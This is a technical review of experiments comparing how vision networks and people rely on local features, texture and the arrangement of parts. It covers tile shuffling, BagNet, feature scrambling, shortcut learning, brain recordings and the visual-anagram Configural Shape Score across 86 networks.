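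Kim and colleagues point out that the shape bias score can hide large differences in how often networks name either the shape or the texture. A network that names the shape in 8 per cent of images and the texture in 2 per cent gets the same score as one that manages 80 and 20 per cent. The score also depends on which answers are permitted. With all 1,000 ImageNet labels available, convolutional networks named the shape in 4 per cent of cue-conflict images on average and the texture in 21 per cent. When Kim and colleagues counted only the benchmark's own categories, the averages were 20 and 30 per cent. Dividing the shape average by the sum of the two averages gives a shape bias of 16 per cent in the first case and 40 per cent in the second, for the same networks and pictures.

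Burgert and colleagues argue more broadly that a network's preference when shape and texture conflict does not show which of the two it needs. A network might follow texture when an image is full of it, yet still classify an ordinary photograph well with the texture removed. Some later researchers have accepted this distinction. *The Shape of Events* (2026) reports networks with an unusually high shape bias, but presents this as a shift in preference, not as proof that the networks rely less on texture. It treats tile shuffling as a complementary test.

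### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues measured reliance on shape, texture and colour by removing one kind of evidence at a time from a photograph and recording how much accuracy was left. They shuffled tiles in a 3 × 3 grid to suppress overall shape and in a 6 × 6 grid to suppress local shape. To suppress texture, they used a bilateral filter, which replaces each pixel with an average of nearby pixels of similar colour. The filter smooths a cat's fur into flat patches but leaves the edge of the ear fairly sharp. They removed colour by converting the photograph to greyscale.

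The experiment used 50 photographs from each of 16 categories and tested 20 people. Each person saw every photograph once, in one of its five versions, so nobody could recognise a shuffled dog from having seen it whole. Each picture appeared for 200 milliseconds, and the person then chose a category name or "not clear". The table shows accuracy on the altered photographs as a percentage of each observer's accuracy on intact ones, which was between 93 and 97 per cent for every observer listed.

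| Observer | 3 × 3 shuffle | 6 × 6 shuffle | Texture suppressed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| CLIP (vision transformer) | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

People coped better than the standard ResNet-50 with photographs cut into 9 or 36 shuffled tiles, and with 36 tiles they kept almost three times as much of their accuracy. This contradicts a common assumption, mentioned for example by Hermann and colleagues, that grid scrambling makes pictures nearly unrecognisable to people while barely affecting convolutional networks. The assumption may still hold for very small tiles.

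The results also count against the idea that ResNet-50 relies mainly on texture. The standard ResNet-50 lost nearly three quarters of its accuracy on the 6 × 6 grid, even though each tile kept all its fur or feathers. A network that needed only texture should have done well. The standard network lost much less accuracy when the filter smoothed the texture or when the tiles were big enough to hold an ear. Burgert and colleagues conclude that it relies above all on local shape, and that modern training reduces this reliance.

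Burgert and colleagues found a similar pattern on the full set of 1,000 ImageNet classes, where suppressing local shape harmed recognition more than suppressing texture for 88 per cent of classes. The exceptions included zebra, corn, spider's web and stone wall, which all have a distinctive repeating surface. Models of the same design relied more on texture when trained on satellite and aerial photographs, and more on colour when trained on medical images.

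Part of the disagreement with Geirhos and colleagues is about what "texture" means. They contrasted texture with an object's global shape, and they counted a crowd of bottles as a texture even though each bottle has a shape. They would call a network that detects bottle necks anywhere in the picture texture-biased, while Burgert would say it relies on local shape. Both sides agree that a standard ResNet-50 depends heavily on local features but disagree about which ones.

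The comparison between cues is weaker than the comparison between observers, because Burgert and colleagues did not suppress every cue equally. The 6 × 6 shuffle reduced the score for edges to 18 per cent of its original value, while a filter almost identical to the one in the human study reduced the score for fine detail only to 52 per cent. Networks may have lost less accuracy when texture was suppressed partly because about half of it remained. Kim and colleagues similarly argue that the method does not fully account for low-level texture. They also object to its use of ratios, but this matters little here because all observers in the table started from nearly the same accuracy on intact photographs.

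### How far the human advantage holds up

Burgert and colleagues chose most of the photographs because a ResNet-50 classified them most confidently. These pictures are unusually clear, so accuracy on more typical photographs might fall faster for both people and models. If the selection gave either an advantage, it should have been ResNet-50, so it is unlikely to explain why people did better.

The scoring rule affects the best networks more. If a network's highest-scoring category counts as its answer even when its total probability is not above 0.5, ConvNeXtV2 keeps 97.9 per cent of its accuracy on the coarse grid and 74.8 per cent on the fine one, about the same as people. The human advantage over ConvNeXtV2 therefore depends on the scoring rule. The standard ResNet-50 improves only to 88.0 and 36.1 per cent, so people still outperform it under the looser rule.

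The false edges between shuffled tiles also reduce accuracy. Burgert and colleagues measured this effect by copying the tile borders from a shuffled photograph and drawing them over the intact one. With an 8 × 8 grid, the borders alone reduced the standard ResNet-50 to 54 per cent of its usual accuracy, and full shuffling reduced it to 7 per cent. With a 4 × 4 grid, the figures were 81 and 55 per cent. The borders can account for between two fifths and a half of this network's loss, although they also interrupt some real contours. ConvNeXtV2 kept 91 per cent of its usual accuracy with the 8 × 8 borders and 35 per cent with full shuffling, so most of its loss came from the shuffling itself. The standard ResNet-50's score of 27.6 per cent on the 6 × 6 grid probably makes it look more dependent on local shape than it is.

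Training may also have prepared some networks for the test. In a popular method called CutMix, the computer pastes a rectangle from one photograph into another, and the network has to predict both labels in proportion to their areas. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that some training methods resemble their alterations, and the training settings they list suggest that this could matter a good deal. Of the eight networks listed with CutMix, seven kept 61 to 76 per cent of their accuracy on the 6 × 6 grid, and the eighth, ConvMixer, kept 44 per cent. The four listed without it kept 22 to 42 per cent. The networks differ in many other ways, so this is only a correlation. If CutMix does help, it may be because the network often has to identify an object from the part the pasted rectangle leaves visible. It probably doesn't teach networks to ignore seams, since the ResNet-50 with modern training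 kept just 55 per cent with the 8 × 8 borders, almost the same as the standard one.

### When networks train on the shuffled pictures

The networks in Burgert's study had never trained on shuffled tiles, but Malik, Crowder and Mingolla (2022), in *Extreme Image Transformations Affect Humans and Machines Differently*, trained a separate copy of each of their networks on each kind of altered picture. They also recruited 32 people online and kept the results of 30. Participants had only 11 practice pictures, then chose from ten categories with no time limit.

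The photographs were 320 pixels wide. People named every picture correctly when the tiles were 160 or 80 pixels wide (a 2 × 2 or 4 × 4 grid), but their accuracy fell to 53 per cent with 40-pixel tiles and 33 per cent with 20-pixel tiles. ResNet-50 scored between 85 and 87 per cent with every tile size, about the same as its 86 per cent on intact photographs. But VOneResNet50, whose first stage imitates the brain's primary visual cortex, fell from 72 per cent on intact photographs to 49 per cent with the smallest tiles.

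The scores that show ResNet-50 far ahead of people on small tiles come from different sets of photographs. The network was tested on 3,925 photographs, while people saw only three for each tile size. On the photographs people saw, ResNet-50 got none of the three right with 20-pixel tiles, one with 40-pixel tiles and two with each of the larger sizes. Three photographs are far too few to measure a network's accuracy, and people's scores may also depend on which three they saw. People plausibly do badly with very small tiles, but the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

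When Malik and colleagues moved every pixel to a random place, people scored 13 per cent, close to the 10 per cent expected from guessing. A ResNet-50 trained on such pictures scored 47 per cent on the full test set. The pictures retain only the amounts of each colour, so the network must have learned which colours tend to go with which category. People could perhaps learn some of this too, given thousands of labelled examples.

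An earlier study by two of the same researchers, Crowder and Malik's *Robustness of Humans and Machines on Object Recognition with Extreme Image Transformations* (2022), gave a different result. People recognised all the tile-shuffled pictures, while ResNet-50 scored between 29 and 45 per cent even after training on such pictures. But Crowder and Malik were the only human subjects, and they chose from five options while the network chose from 100 classes. They also saw the same few pictures under several alterations, so they might have remembered some.

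### Why the silhouettes gave the opposite result

Baker and colleagues found that VGG-19 recognised scrambled silhouettes that most people did not, whereas in Burgert's experiment people recognised shuffled photographs better than a standard ResNet-50 did. The two experiments differ in nearly every respect that could affect the outcome.

| | Baker and colleagues | Burgert and colleagues | Malik and colleagues |
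|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures | 6 black silhouettes | 800 colour photographs | Colour photographs, 3 per tile size for people |
| Pieces | Large parts, cut by hand | 9 or 36 square tiles | 4 to 256 square tiles |
| Colour and texture | None | Intact within each tile | Intact within each tile |
| Viewing time for people | 1 second, then unlimited | 0.2 seconds | Unlimited |
| Choices for people | Any name | 16 names or "not clear" | 10 names |
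| Network counted as correct if | Right label in top 5 of 1,000 | Right category above 0.5 | Top label of 10 is right |
| Network trained on scrambled pictures | No | No | Yes |
| People correct | 28%, then 37% | 94% and 74% | 100% down to 33% |
| Network correct | 5 of 6 (VGG-19) | 79% and 26% (ResNet-50) | 85–87% (ResNet-50) |

People probably did better on the photographs than on the silhouettes mainly because of what each piece contains. A tile from a photograph of a dog may show brown fur, a wet nose or an eye, and any of these narrows down the answer even when the tile is in the wrong place. A piece of a black silhouette shows only its contour, and many objects have somewhat similar contours. People can therefore name an object from local features when those features are rich enough. Participants in Burgert's study also chose from a short list of names, which would have helped someone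 who had seen little more than fur, whereas the students looking at silhouettes had to think of a name. Viewing time cannot explain the better results, because people saw the photographs for only a fifth as long.

The networks' accuracy depends on where the cuts fall. Baker and colleagues cut the silhouettes into large parts and kept most of the contour, so features such as the hammer's claw stayed intact. A 3 × 3 grid also leaves many parts whole, and the standard ResNet-50 kept 83 per cent of its accuracy on it. A 6 × 6 grid slices through the parts and adds straight edges. ResNet-50's accuracy collapsed on this grid, much as VGG-19's did when Baker and colleagues gave the silhouettes a sawtooth edge. The two networks are different, but a reliance on short, unbroken stretches of contour would explain both sets of results.

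On ordinary photographs cut into 9 or 36 shuffled tiles, people do much better than a standard ResNet-50 and about as well as the best networks in Burgert's study. A network trained only on normal photographs did beat people on scrambled silhouettes, but these had no colour or texture to help people, and the network could choose five labels. Networks also have an advantage when they are trained on scrambled pictures and the tiles are very small. With tiles 20 pixels wide, Malik and colleagues' ResNet-50 was only about one percentage point less accurate than on intact photographs, so it needed almost no information about where the tiles belonged to tell ten kinds of object apart.

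## Why local features are enough to classify most photographs

The ResNet-50 that Malik and colleagues trained on shuffled tiles only had to distinguish ten kinds of object. The arrangement of parts might matter more for ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Brendel and Bethge tested this in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (2019) with BagNet, a network that by design cannot relate parts of a picture more than 33 pixels apart. BagNet still classifies most ImageNet photographs correctly.

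### How BagNet adds up its evidence

BagNet is a modern version of the bag-of-features model, which was popular before deep learning. Bag-of-features programs had a list of small visual patterns and counted how often each one occurred in a picture, ignoring its position. The name comes from a way of sorting documents by counting their words and ignoring word order. For the best of these programs, the right ImageNet label was among the five highest-ranked labels for about 75 per cent of photographs.

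BagNet learns its own patterns. Brendel and Bethge started from ResNet-50 and replaced most of its 3 × 3 filters with 1 × 1 filters, which combine the maps at a single position. This limits the growth of the receptive field. The three versions of BagNet have receptive fields 9, 17 and 33 pixels wide. The input pictures are 224 pixels wide, so even the largest field covers about 2 per cent of the picture's area.

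At each position, the network converts the small region in its receptive field into 2,048 feature values. From these it computes one number for every class, which measures how strongly the region suggests that class. The score for a class is the average of these numbers over all regions:

s_c = (1/N) Σ e_c(p_i)

Here, p_i is one of the N regions, e_c(p_i) is the evidence it gives for class c, and s_c is the score for that class. Softmax then turns the scores into probabilities, as in other networks. The formula doesn't include the regions' positions, and a sum is the same in any order, so rearranging the regions leaves every score unchanged.

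Suppose a picture consists of four tiles, each tile is one region, and the only classes are "cat" and "dog".

| | Tile 1 | Tile 2 | Tile 3 | Tile 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence for "cat" | 2.0 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Evidence for "dog" | 0.5 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The averages give "cat" a probability of 62 per cent in all 24 possible orders of the tiles. The first tile, which might show an ear, gives "cat" 82 per cent on its own. The probability for the whole picture is lower because the average includes the third tile, perhaps plain brown fur, which favours "dog". A network of this kind can therefore give a class a higher probability from one tile than from the whole picture.

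The regions in a real BagNet overlap, so shuffling tiles cuts through some of them. A region that straddles a seam then contains bits of tiles that used to be far apart, which changes its evidence. On the 6 × 6 grid that Burgert and colleagues used, about two thirds of all possible 9-pixel regions lie within a single tile, but only 2 or 3 per cent of 33-pixel regions do. On their 3 × 3 grid, about 45 per cent of 33-pixel regions lie within a single tile. Even a pure bag of features could therefore do badly on shuffled tiles.

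### What a 33-pixel region can show

*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* reports that BagNet puts the right label first for 41.4 per cent of ImageNet photographs with 9-pixel regions, 55.1 per cent with 17-pixel regions and 61.3 per cent with 33-pixel regions. Random guessing would be right 0.1 per cent of the time, and a standard ResNet-50 is right about 76 per cent of the time. Brendel and Bethge instead counted an answer as correct if the right label was among the top five, and the 17-pixel version scored 80.5 per cent, about the same as AlexNet, while the 33-pixel version scored 87.6 per cent. All three versions have a Configural Shape Score below 6 per cent, meaning that they almost never name both objects when two pictures contain the same pieces in different arrangements.

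Because each region contributes a separate number, Brendel and Bethge could see which regions had decided an answer. Some of the strongest evidence came from parts of the object, such as a flamingo's beak or the keys of a typewriter. Other evidence came from things that often appear with the object. The best sign of a tench, a large fish, was fingers against a greenish background, because people often photograph the fish in an angler's hands.

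The same features explain many of BagNet's errors. Typewriter keys often counted as evidence for a handheld computer. In a photograph of a cleaver with some cucumber, the edges of the green pieces looked like the edge of an apple, and BagNet classified the photograph as "Granny Smith". The ordinary network VGG-16 also misclassified it.

BagNet largely counts how many regions suggest each class, and the exact strength of each region's evidence matters little. When Brendel and Bethge used a well-chosen threshold to reduce that evidence to a yes or a no, top-five accuracy fell by only 3 to 4 percentage points.

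### How close ordinary networks come to BagNet

BagNet shows that local features are enough to classify most of ImageNet, but ordinary networks could still work differently. One way to find out is to test whether they also add up evidence from each region independently. In BagNet, a region has the same effect on a class's score whatever the rest of the picture contains, so five loose wheels would be stronger evidence for "bicycle" than an actual bicycle. Covering several well-separated squares at once must therefore lower the score by the sum of the drops from covering each square alone.

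Brendel and Bethge made this comparison with squares that together covered about a quarter of the picture, filling each with its average colour. VGG-16 behaved much like BagNet, with little interaction between parts more than about 30 pixels apart. Deeper and more accurate networks showed stronger interactions.

They also used BagNet to choose which parts of a picture to cover. They covered the 100 small squares that the 17-pixel version ranked as most important, about an eighth of the picture, and showed the result to the ordinary networks. The average probability of the leading class dropped to 15 per cent in VGG-16, 26 per cent in ResNet-50 and 37 per cent in the deeper ResNet-152. Covering these squares lowered the probability more than covering the ones chosen by four standard methods, even though those methods analyse the ordinary network itself. The ordinary networks therefore depend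 on many of the same places as BagNet, though the deeper ones are less affected when those places are covered.

A third test scrambles the picture without cutting it into tiles. In *Texture Synthesis Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2015) start from random noise and adjust the pixels until the new picture has the same Gram matrices as the original. These matrices are the position-free totals that style transfer uses to copy a texture. From a photograph of an object, this produces a texturised version in which small areas look right but are scattered. Matching more of the network's layers makes the intact areas larger.

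When Brendel and Bethge gave texturised photographs to VGG-16, its accuracy fell only from 90.1 to 79.4 per cent. They say the pictures are much harder for people to recognise, but give no human scores. The test is also partly circular, because the method builds each picture to match a VGG network's responses and so preserves whatever VGG detects. The method does not work for ResNets, perhaps because they rely more on interactions between distant parts of the image.

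Gatys and colleagues had already found that a simple classifier could name objects from the Gram matrix of VGG-19's last pooling layer, which doesn't record where features occur. The right label was in the classifier's top five for 87.7 per cent of photographs, compared with 88.6 per cent for the full network. The positions of VGG-19's deepest features therefore add almost nothing to its accuracy. But each of those features has a nominal receptive field 268 pixels wide, larger than the picture, so a single feature could still reflect how several parts are arranged.

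### Arrangement up to an intermediate scale

In *A novel feature-scrambling approach reveals the capacity of convolutional neural networks*, Farahat, Effenberger and Vinck (2022) scrambled the arrangement of image features without damaging the features themselves, by shuffling them inside a network after its early layers had detected them. They used three datasets: ImageNet; a set of 37,322 animal photographs in 50 classes; and a set of 75,471 line sketches in 125 classes, which have contours but no texture.

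The experimenters first trained networks with limited receptive fields, much like BagNets. They then froze each one and trained a second network on its output. The second network could combine features from neighbouring positions, layer by layer, until its receptive field covered the whole picture. If the arrangement of the features helps classify objects, the second network should improve accuracy, and scrambling its input should remove most of the improvement.

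When the first network had small receptive fields, adding the second improved accuracy a little on both sets of photographs and a lot on the sketches. A version of the second network that could not combine features from different positions helped only slightly, so the extra layers were not the main reason for the improvement. Farahat and colleagues then trained the second network on features in a scrambled order, using the same order for every picture so that the network could adapt to it. Trained this way, it did not improve accuracy on the photographs and improved it less on the sketches.

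They also scrambled the features only during testing. Accuracy fell slightly for the animals, more for ImageNet and drastically for the sketches. This test may exaggerate how much arrangement matters, because the second network had never trained on scrambled features. But swapping features only between neighbouring positions reduced accuracy much less, so disrupting the overall arrangement was probably the main cause of the drop.

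Scrambling affected some ImageNet classes far more than others. With features 11 pixels wide, some classes kept 91 per cent of their score after scrambling, while others kept 5 per cent. The least affected were mostly classes with a distinctive surface, such as zebra, brain coral and rapeseed. The most affected included water tower, electric locomotive and horse cart. These classes were much less sensitive to scrambling with larger features, presumably because a larger feature already includes some of the arrangement.

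The networks used arrangement only up to a certain size. Even on sketches, the first network improved little once its receptive field was more than 47 pixels wide, enough to cover 4 to 5 per cent of the picture. Farahat and colleagues found no evidence that any of their networks captured the shape of the whole object. They suggest that medium-sized features are the most useful for naming things. A short curve occurs in pictures of almost everything, while a complete outline is very specific but rarely recurs from one picture to the next. A medium-sized feature such as a dog's nose is visible in many photographs of dogs and in few of anything else.

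An ordinary convolutional network trained on ImageNet is therefore fairly close to a bag of features, but its features are larger than BagNet's and have some internal arrangement. The best BagNet is about 15 percentage points less accurate than a standard ResNet-50, which gives a rough measure of how much the larger features help. More weights seem to help less. When Farahat and colleagues widened their network with an 11-pixel receptive field until it had as many weights as one with a 227-pixel field, its accuracy on animals and sketches rose only slightly. *Shape or Texture* (2021) found that BagNets have more units that encode texture than ResNet-50, and that the number of units encoding shape falls as the receptive field shrinks.

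### Why training settles on these features

ResNet-50 has a receptive field wide enough to learn the arrangement of a whole object, but nothing in its training requires it to. The gradient that raises the correct label's score is proportional to one minus the label's probability. If stripes and ears already give "tabby" a probability of 0.99, the gradient is fifty times smaller than at a probability of 0.5. That photograph then does very little to train the network to use other helpful evidence, such as the position of the ears relative to the eyes. Brendel and Bethge make a similar point about ImageNet as a whole: local features are enough for the task, so solving it does not require a network to learn more.

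This explains why training can stop at local features, but not why a network would learn them first. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish between a feature's predictivity, or how reliably it indicates the right label, and its availability, or how easily a network can extract it from the input. To control both properties, they created artificial data with two classes and two features. One feature indicated the right class 90 per cent of the time. The other was usually less reliable, but they amplified it to give it a larger effect on the input.

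The networks relied on the amplified feature more than an ideal classifier would. With enough amplification, it influenced their classifications more than the more reliable feature did. Deeper networks were more biased, while linear networks, which lack steps such as setting negative sums to zero, were relatively unbiased.

Hermann and colleagues also derived the trade-off mathematically for a very wide network with one hidden layer. Their formula uses a feature's amplification, a, and the distance between the two classes on that feature, μ, which is larger for more predictive features. Under some simplifying assumptions, the network is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product a × μ. A feature that is right 90 per cent of the time has a μ of 1.28, and one that is right 85 per cent of the time has a μ of 1.04. The network is therefore more sensitive to the less reliable feature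 if that feature's amplification is more than about 1.24 times as large. This threshold applies only to the simplified network, and some of the experiments used an amplification ratio of 64 to 1.

The area a feature covers in a picture can have the same effect as amplification. Hermann and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on pictures of a circle and a square whose colours indicated the class. The network relied more on the larger shape, even when its colour predicted the class less reliably. A cat's fur covers far more pixels than the outline of its ears, and the background may cover more than the whole cat, so both fur and background would be highly available. In photographs of birds on land or water, the network classified the birds more accurately when the experimenters shrank a misleading background or removed its colour. Relying on such features also leads to errors when familiar objects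 appear in unfamiliar surroundings.

Small features are not always the easiest for a network to extract, though. In the 2020 study of texture bias, networks learned to name large letters at least as well as the small letters that formed them. But an H has much the same outline in every picture. A cat's outline changes whenever it turns or curls up, so the overall arrangement may be harder to extract and less reliable in photographs than it is for letters.

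Predictivity and availability can also be hard to separate in real data. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that a feature's measured availability rises when the feature agrees with the correct label more often. Texture may be easy for networks to learn partly because it predicts ImageNet labels so well.

### Features that people overlook

People can fail to learn a local feature even when it is clearly visible and always indicates the correct category. Malhotra, Dujmović and Bowers (2022), in *Feature blindness*, taught people and a ResNet-50 to sort artificial figures into five categories. Each figure was made of coloured spots grouped into segments that formed an overall shape. Both the shape and one other feature indicated the category. Depending on the experiment, the other feature was the colour and position of a single spot, the colour of one segment, the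 average size of the spots, or the colour of the whole figure.

After training, the experimenters scattered the segments at random to remove the shape and leave only the other feature. When that feature was the spot, segment or size, people scored between 20 and 24 per cent, no better than guessing, because they had learned only the shape. The ResNet-50, pretrained on ImageNet, learned something about the shape but relied more on the other feature.

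In another version, the shape was present in only 80 per cent of the training pictures, while the other feature was in all of them. People still relied on shape, but the network now relied almost entirely on the other feature. The exception for people was the colour of the whole figure, which 13 of 25 participants relied on when it was as reliable as the shape, and 18 of another 25 relied on when it was more reliable.

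Distraction by the shape did not fully explain why people missed other features. When Malhotra and colleagues removed the shape from the training pictures too, people scored 99 per cent with the colour of the whole figure and 52 per cent with spot size. People still guessed when the feature was the colour of one segment or the position of one spot, while the network learned all four features. The researchers then told new participants which feature to look for, showed them two examples, tripled the viewing time to three seconds and offered a larger bonus. The results were much the same.

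Malhotra and colleagues suspect that these tasks demand too much of people's working memory, because participants must compare several colours or positions with those they remember from earlier pictures. Practice may also matter. The participants who knew which feature to look for had 300 training trials, while a network can go through its training pictures many times. People have also spent their lives naming objects by shape, but giving a network a similar preference beforehand did not make it behave like a person. A ResNet-50 trained on repainted photographs still favoured the other feature when that feature was more reliable than shape, even when the experimenters froze all but the last layer.

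People probably did use local features with Burgert's shuffled photographs. But they already knew those features, whereas Malhotra's participants had to learn new and arbitrary ones, which is much easier for a network.

### Texture-like responses in the brain

*Texture-like representation of objects in human visual cortex* (Jagadeesh and Gardner, 2022) tested whether the brain areas that respond most to objects are sensitive to how an object's parts are arranged. The study used photographs and scrambled versions, similar to those of Gatys and colleagues, that had the same complex features in different places. People easily picked out the real object. Brain-scan responses from object-selective areas barely distinguished it from the scrambled versions, and the same was true of networks trained on ImageNet. The brain responses did distinguish between categories of image, so noise in the scans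 does not explain the failure.

*Texture bias in primate ventral visual cortex* reports similar evidence from recordings in the inferior temporal cortex of macaques, a late stage of the visual system. The responses contained information about both shape and texture, but pictures with the same texture produced similar responses more consistently than pictures with the same shape. This texture bias was about as strong as in artificial networks.

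Later visual areas may still respond more strongly to whole objects than earlier ones do. *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds* used two image generators to find pictures that made neurons respond strongly. One tended to produce textures and the other objects. The object generator gradually became more effective, relative to the texture generator, from earlier to later areas, although the two also differed in design and training.

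If object-selective areas respond similarly to an object and its scrambled version, people must work out the arrangement through some further step. Jagadeesh and Gardner found that the brain responses contained information about the arrangement, because weighting the responses differently for each image made the real object stand out more. In the Stanford dissertation *Texture and object representation for human visual perception*, Jagadeesh (2022) suggests that visual cortex provides a general set of complex features, which attention and the task then select and combine.

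## Networks that do use the arrangement of parts

Most of the networks described so far were trained on ImageNet labels, a task for which local features are nearly enough. Some networks trained in other ways rely far more on how the parts fit together. The main evidence comes from *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, in which Fenil Doshi and three colleagues at Harvard University tested 86 trained networks on pairs of pictures made of the same pieces in different places.

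### Two animals from the same 16 tiles

In one pair of pictures, the same 16 square tiles form a wolf in one order and an elephant in another. Doshi and colleagues made these pictures with a diffusion model, a network that has learned to estimate the noise in a noisy picture. To create an ordinary picture, a program gives the network random noise and a description, such as "a wolf". The network estimates the noise, the program subtracts a little of it, and they repeat these steps many times until the picture is clear.

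An anagram needs two estimates at every step. The program first gives the network the current picture, z, with the description of a wolf. It then rearranges the tiles of z and gives the network this version with the description of an elephant. Finally, it puts the tiles of the second estimate back in their original places and adds the two estimates together:

combined estimate = ε(z, wolf) + P⁻¹[ε(P(z), elephant)]

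Here, ε is the estimated noise, P moves the tiles to their new places, and P⁻¹ moves them back. Each step makes the same pixels look more like a wolf with the tiles in one order and more like an elephant with them in the other. The program does this at 64 × 64 pixels and then refines the result at 256 × 256. All the descriptions specified simple black paint on a grey background, so the animals have much the same surface. The set covers nine animals (bear, rabbit, cat, elephant, frog, lizard, tiger, turtle and wolf) and contains 72 pairs.

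A network gets each picture separately, and its answer is whichever of the nine animals scores highest. The Configural Shape Score is the share of pairs in which it names both animals correctly:

Configural Shape Score = pairs with both animals named correctly ÷ all pairs

A guess is right one time in nine, so the chance of guessing both animals is 1 in 81, or 1.2 per cent.

A network that only added up the evidence inside each tile would give both pictures the same label. That label could be right for only one of them, so the network would score zero, which is worse than guessing.

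The two pictures in a pair do differ slightly at a local level, because new contours form where the tiles meet. The experimenters also cropped each picture to 224 pixels, which cuts a quarter off the width of the tiles along the sides, and these are not the same tiles in both pictures. The smallest of these differences help little. BagNet uses regions that straddle the seams but are at most 33 pixels wide, and its three versions named both animals in one, two and four of the 72 pairs.

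This control does not rule out larger local features. The tiles are 64 pixels wide, and a feature 100 pixels wide could detect a wolf's head assembled from several tiles without information about the legs or tail. A high score therefore shows that a network uses the arrangement of the tiles, but not necessarily that it uses the arrangement of the whole animal.

### How the 86 networks scored

The scores ranged from near zero to nearly the human level. The highest scores came from vision transformers trained on captioned images, such as SigLIP and EVA-CLIP, or on unlabeled images, such as DINOv2.

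| Network | Learned from | ImageNet accuracy | Configural Shape Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet, three versions | Labels | 41–61% | 1–6% |
| ResNet-50 | Labels | About 76% | 16.7% |
| ViT-B/16 (vision transformer) | Labels | 76.4% | 23.6% |
| DINOv2-B/14 (vision transformer) | Pictures alone | 84.1% | 61.1% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 (vision transformer) | Captions | 75.0% | 77.8% |

The two ViT-B/16 networks have similar designs and almost the same ImageNet accuracy, but the one trained on labels solved 17 of the 72 pairs and the one trained on captions solved 56. ImageNet accuracy is therefore a weak indicator of whether a network uses the arrangement of parts.

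Part of this gap could come from how the experimenters obtained the answers. SigLIP compared each picture with the animals' names, while the other network's answer came from its scores for ImageNet classes. But EVA-CLIP also reached 77.8 per cent with answers that came from ImageNet classes, so the method of answering is unlikely to explain most of the gap.

Doshi and colleagues also tested people, who saw each picture for 750 milliseconds, then half a second of visual noise, and then clicked on one of nine icons. The paper plots the human score as a line on a chart but doesn't give the number, and it describes the best networks as approaching that score.

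The unfamiliar style of the pictures, which show animals in black paint, does not seem to be the main reason for low scores. The paper reports that even low-scoring networks can name single pictures from the set. Networks trained on photographs repainted in the style of paintings also scored about the same as ordinary ones.

With 72 pairs, a single pair changes the score by 1.4 percentage points. The researchers therefore repeated the test with 1,440 pairs and found a correlation of 0.99 between the old and new scores. The ranking of the networks is thus reliable for pictures of this kind, but it is unknown how well it would hold for furniture or photographs.

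### A higher shape bias without a higher score

Several training methods raise a network's shape bias, its tendency to follow shape when shape and texture conflict. Doshi and colleagues looked at three: training on repainted photographs, adversarial training (which uses images altered to cause mistakes), and a method that keeps only the strongest responses in each layer. All three raised shape bias substantially but had little or no effect on the Configural Shape Score. Across all 86 networks, the two measures correlated at 0.64, so each accounts for about 41 per cent of the variation in the other.

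The paper uses a corrected version of shape bias that also takes into account how often a network names the shape at all:

corrected shape bias = √[shape answers ÷ (shape + texture answers)] × √[shape answers ÷ all answers]

The corrected measure separates networks that the usual formula scores alike. A network that identifies the shape in 8 per cent of images and the texture in 2 per cent scores 0.25, while one that identifies them in 80 and 20 per cent scores 0.80. Even so, the corrected measure correlates only moderately with how much a network uses the arrangement of parts.

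Another test supports the suspicion that the textured background of cue-conflict images pushes networks towards texture. When the experimenters removed texture from the background but not from the object, shape bias rose by about as much as it does after training on repainted photographs, even though the networks were unchanged. They also found that the pixels that influenced a ResNet-50 trained on repainted photographs often lay in small, richly textured fragments instead of across the whole object.

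### Blocking attention between distant patches

In a vision transformer, information can pass from one patch to another only through attention, so blocking some of the connections shows which ones matter. Doshi and colleagues did this in DINOv2-B/14, which divides a picture into 256 patches, each 14 pixels wide. They changed one layer at a time, letting each patch draw only on patches within one or two horizontal or vertical steps. In the opposite condition, each patch could draw only on patches farther away. The extra vector that collects information for the final answer could still draw on every patch.

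Restricting attention to nearby patches sharply lowered the Configural Shape Score, especially in the middle layers, and greatly changed the extra vector. Restricting attention to distant patches had little or no effect on either. The vision transformer trained on labels, which already had a low score, depended less on distant patches.

The two conditions blocked very different numbers of connections, though. At most 13 of the 256 patches lie within two steps of a given patch, including the patch itself, so the near condition blocked about 95 per cent of the possible connections and the far condition only about 5 per cent. The near condition might therefore have done more damage regardless of where the useful information was. A fairer comparison would block the same number of connections in both conditions.

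In the experiment, "distant" means more than two patches away, and two patches span only 28 pixels, less than half the width of a tile. The result shows that DINOv2 needs information from beyond a patch's immediate surroundings, but not whether it has to combine information from opposite ends of the animal.

Large networks can often make up for a disruption in a single layer, so the researchers also blocked distant connections in every layer before or after a chosen point. In all four sizes of DINOv2, the final vector changed most when the blocked layers included the middle ones. In a conference abstract, *When Models See Wholes*, Doshi, Fel and colleagues (2026) suggest a possible reason. They separated information about where a patch is from information about what it contains, and followed both through the layers. In high-scoring networks, the position information stayed intact into the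 deeper layers, where the network could combine it with the content of other patches.

### From shared tiles to shared animals

Attention masking works only on transformers, so Doshi and colleagues used a different method to compare them with convolutional networks. At each layer, they measured how similar a network's responses were to two pictures. They used three types of picture pair, with 60 pairs of each:

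- the same tiles forming different animals, such as a wolf and an elephant
- different tiles forming different animals
- different tiles forming the same animal, such as two wolves

In the early layers of EVA-CLIP, sharing tiles made two pictures more similar than showing the same animal did. Just past the middle of the network, pictures of the same animal started becoming more alike. By the final layers, a wolf and an elephant made of the same tiles were no more similar than a wolf and an elephant made of different ones. In ResNet-50, pictures with the same tiles remained the most similar to the end, and showing the same animal made only a slight difference.

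Across the networks, a higher Configural Shape Score went with a weaker influence of shared tiles in the last layer (correlation −0.70) and a stronger influence of the animal (0.80). The second correlation is less informative than it looks, because a network whose last layer groups wolves with wolves will be good at naming wolves. The results for individual layers are more useful, because they show that the change happens well before the step that produces a label.

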